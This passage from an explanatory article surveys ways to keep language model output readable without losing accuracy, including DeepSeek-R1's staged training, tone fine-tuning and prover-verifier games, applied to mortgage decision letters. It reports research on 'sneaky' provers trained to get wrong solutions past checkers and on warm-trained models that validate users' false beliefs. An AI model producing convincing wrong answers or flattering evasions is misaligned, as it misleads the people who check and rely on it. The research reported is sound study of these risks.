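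Varying the prompts may not be enough to keep the text readable. In the mortgage experiment, the prompts already alternated between two audiences during the correctness stage, and the notes to applicants still became harder to read. More varied prompts might work better, but a correctness reward gives the model no credit for following them.

### In later stages

#### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek dealt with poor readability by training a new model in several stages, which Guo, Yang and colleagues describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2025).

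The earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was a pretrained base model trained further with GRPO, without example answers. It earned rewards for correct answers and for separating its reasoning from the answer. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages.

For DeepSeek-R1, the developers went back to the same base model and trained it in four stages:

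| Stage | What happened | Accuracy on AIME 2024 afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Examples | Supervised fine-tuning on a small set of readable, conversational reasoning | 59.0% |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | Rewards for right answers and for keeping to one language | 74.0% |
| 3. More examples | Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 answers, most of them with reasoning | 78.1% |
| 4. Reinforcement learning | Rewards for right answers, along with reward models for helpfulness and safety | 79.8% |

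R1-Zero generated much of the raw data for the first stage. The developers sampled several solutions to each mathematical problem, kept those that were correct and readable, and had another DeepSeek model, V3, polish them. They told V3 to translate the reasoning into the language of the question, which removed the mixing of languages. In the second stage, they added a language reward, the share of words in the target language, to the reward for a right answer.

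R1 was slightly more accurate than R1-Zero and much easier to read, so making the text readable did not have to reduce accuracy overall. But R1 also had far more training, so comparing the two is a poor way to measure how much readability affects accuracy. The fall to 59.0% after the first stage isn't a good measure either, because that model had been trained on only a small set of examples and had not yet had any reinforcement learning. A better measure is the slight loss of performance, mentioned earlier, when the developers rewarded the model for keeping to one language.

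Few lenders could repeat this process, but its first and third stages suggest a less demanding method, which is to take a model's own correct answers, discard the unreadable ones, rewrite the rest and train on the result. Cheng and colleagues could do this with correct loan notes, but they would have to keep denials and approvals in proportion, because if the readable notes were mostly approvals, the filtering would teach the model to favor approvals.

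#### Tone examples

A company that only wants a friendlier tone may not need reinforcement learning. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) fine-tuned models to answer the way people talk, for use in spoken assistants. They had a language model write questions and answers based on Wikipedia, then reword the answers conversationally. They kept only answers with a Flesch reading ease of at least 75. In testing, they counted answers that scored 60 or more as conversational. By the same formula, the plain loan refusal we scored earlier gets 89 and the formal one gets 11.

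Fine-tuning produced readable answers more reliably than prompting alone. When the prompt described the reading ease score and asked for an answer above 60, only 23% to 46% of answers from the models without fine-tuning scored that high. After fine-tuning on 9,000 examples, over 97% did for all three models tested (Llama-3.2-1B and two small models from OpenAI).

With only 100 examples, the two OpenAI models reached 90%. Llama's results depended on the settings. Marquardt and Brule tried 18 combinations, and with 100 examples only three passed 90%, while the others ranged from 23% to 78%. With 1,000 examples, eleven passed. A hundred examples can therefore be enough, but a developer may have to try several learning rates.

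The effect on accuracy is unknown. Marquardt and Brule checked the content with software that scored how similar each answer was in meaning to a reference answer. The similarity rose from 0.79 to about 0.85 in the best cases. But the references had the same conversational tone as the training examples, so some of the rise could come from the tone. Such a measure can also miss small but important errors. "Your income is too low" and "Your income is not too low" share nearly all their words, but only the first is a reason to refuse a loan. Restack, which sells software for running fine-tuned models, sponsored the study.

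### A separate writer

Kirchner and colleagues developed their 2024 prover-verifier games after a model they trained only for correctness began to write solutions that were hard to check. In the games, one model, the "prover", still solved the problem and explained it, but it also had to convince a smaller, weaker model, the "verifier". The prover was trained to play two roles. In the helpful role it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that did. The verifier was then trained on both kinds of solution to tell right from wrong, and the process repeated.

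Over successive rounds, human checkers became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the verifier in training was another model. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, which shows that the same training also produces a model skilled at deceiving people. The helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy on grade-school problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this 20-point loss the legibility tax.

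Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the tax by using two models. They train a "solver" with a correctness reward, then freeze it. A "translator" rewrites each solution so that a verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's final answer. A sneaky version of the translator again tries to get the verifier to accept wrong answers. Kim and Lee prove that at the game's equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one.

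They tested the method with Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator, and with the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. These are the results on 1,024 school arithmetic problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only to be correct | 57.0% |
| Solver with a separate translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be correct and easy to check | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. This is partly expected, because its prompt included that answer and an instruction to end with it. The setup helps developers because accuracy no longer depends on the writing.

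The last row probably overstates the loss in accuracy. Kim and Lee reproduced the older method with different models, and they stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. Their prover also could not reason before writing its solution, so it had to work out the answer and explain it at the same time. They acknowledge that this may be another main cause of the loss.

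The larger gap is that nobody tested whether people could check the translated solutions more easily. Kim and Lee only judged from samples that the solutions became shorter and better structured. Their own example gives reason to doubt that this helps. A librarian lends 42 books on one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. Before its training, the translator wrote out the whole calculation, including 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it gave 42, 126 and the answer, 168, without the addition. The sneaky translator's final version gave the same two steps but the wrong answer, 126, so a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which solution is correct.

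One example proves little about the method, but it shows the kind of step a solution may leave out and still satisfy a small verifier. A verifier doesn't need that step written out if it can do the addition itself or has learned what right answers tend to look like, but people who check quickly might.

### Can style change on its own?

All of these methods assume that developers can change the style they dislike without changing anything else. Chang and colleagues, whose rewriting experiments came up earlier, have a way to measure how far this assumption holds. They score a text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, with each score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They represent a user's request as an arrow from the original text's scores to the scores the user wants, and the model's rewrite as an arrow from the original text's scores to the scores of the rewrite.

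The side-effect score is the length of the part of the model's arrow that is perpendicular to the request, divided by the arrow's full length. Suppose a user asks for a text with a difficulty 0.4 lower and no other change, and the model lowers both difficulty and formality by 0.3. The arrow's length is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.3/0.42 = 0.71. A perfect rewrite would score 0. The model also covered only three-quarters of the requested distance, which is measured separately.

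Chang and colleagues tried better prompts, choosing the best of many rewrites, and reinforcement learning. These helped to different degrees, but side effects remained a problem, partly because scores that look separate depend on the same features of a text. For example, word length affects both formality and reading difficulty.

The measure covers only style, so a developer also needs to know whether a change in style changes the answers, as warmth training did. Ibrahim and colleagues used a model to reword their training conversations and told it to preserve every factual detail, so the extra errors probably didn't come from mistakes in the examples.

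Nature published the study in April 2026. According to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), its title is now *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The claim in the 2025 version was that such training "makes them less reliable". The word "can" fits the evidence better, given Shi and colleagues' results with smaller models.

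Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describe the warm models as up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate a user's false beliefs. The average rise in errors, given earlier, was much smaller than 30%.

The mistakes are often friendly evasions. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, while a warmer one may call it "an interesting response", which could leave a reader believing the myth. Such a reply would score highly on most measures of style, and might also score highly on a measure of similarity in meaning because it stays on topic.

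Prompts can also change a model's tone. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, telling the models to be warm affected accuracy much as training did, but the effects were smaller and less consistent. This fits the explanation based on shared weights, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. Switching from training to prompting therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

### What each remedy assumes

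| Remedy | What it assumes | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator alongside the correctness reward (VARL) | Developers have many good examples of the same kind of text | Code repairs, or letters from an organization with a good archive |
| Code that scores surface features | The unwanted change shows up in things a program can count | Sentences or paragraphs that grew too long |
| Language reward | Readers need to follow the reasoning enough to justify some lost accuracy | Tutoring, or public services in languages other than English |
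| Mixed personas | The model can already write in the styles wanted, and users will ask for them in the prompt | Assistants that play many roles |
| Repeated rounds of examples and rewards (DeepSeek-R1) | Developers can afford several stages and a lot of filtered data | General-purpose models |
| Short fine-tuning for tone | Someone tests the answers again afterward | Spoken assistants with low stakes |
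| Separate writer | Software can hold the answer fixed, and the explanation survives rewriting | Decisions with a few fixed outcomes, such as loans |

For mortgage notes, a separate writing model looks like the best choice. The decision is a single word, so software can copy it from the model trained for correctness into the letter, and the officer and the applicant will always see the same decision. Unlike Cheng and colleagues' tone adapter, the writing model does not affect the decision, so developers could train it heavily for plain and polite text without adding any approvals.

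This requires a second round of text generation for each applicant, which costs little compared with a mortgage. The more serious risk is that the writer gets the decision right but the reasons wrong. Kim and Lee's 99.8% counts only matching answers, and a letter could match the decision while blaming the applicant's income for a refusal that was based on debt. Lenders could reduce this risk by having the deciding model list its main reasons in a fixed form, such as "debt-to-income ratio, 52%, limit 43%", and rejecting any letter that omits or adds a reason.
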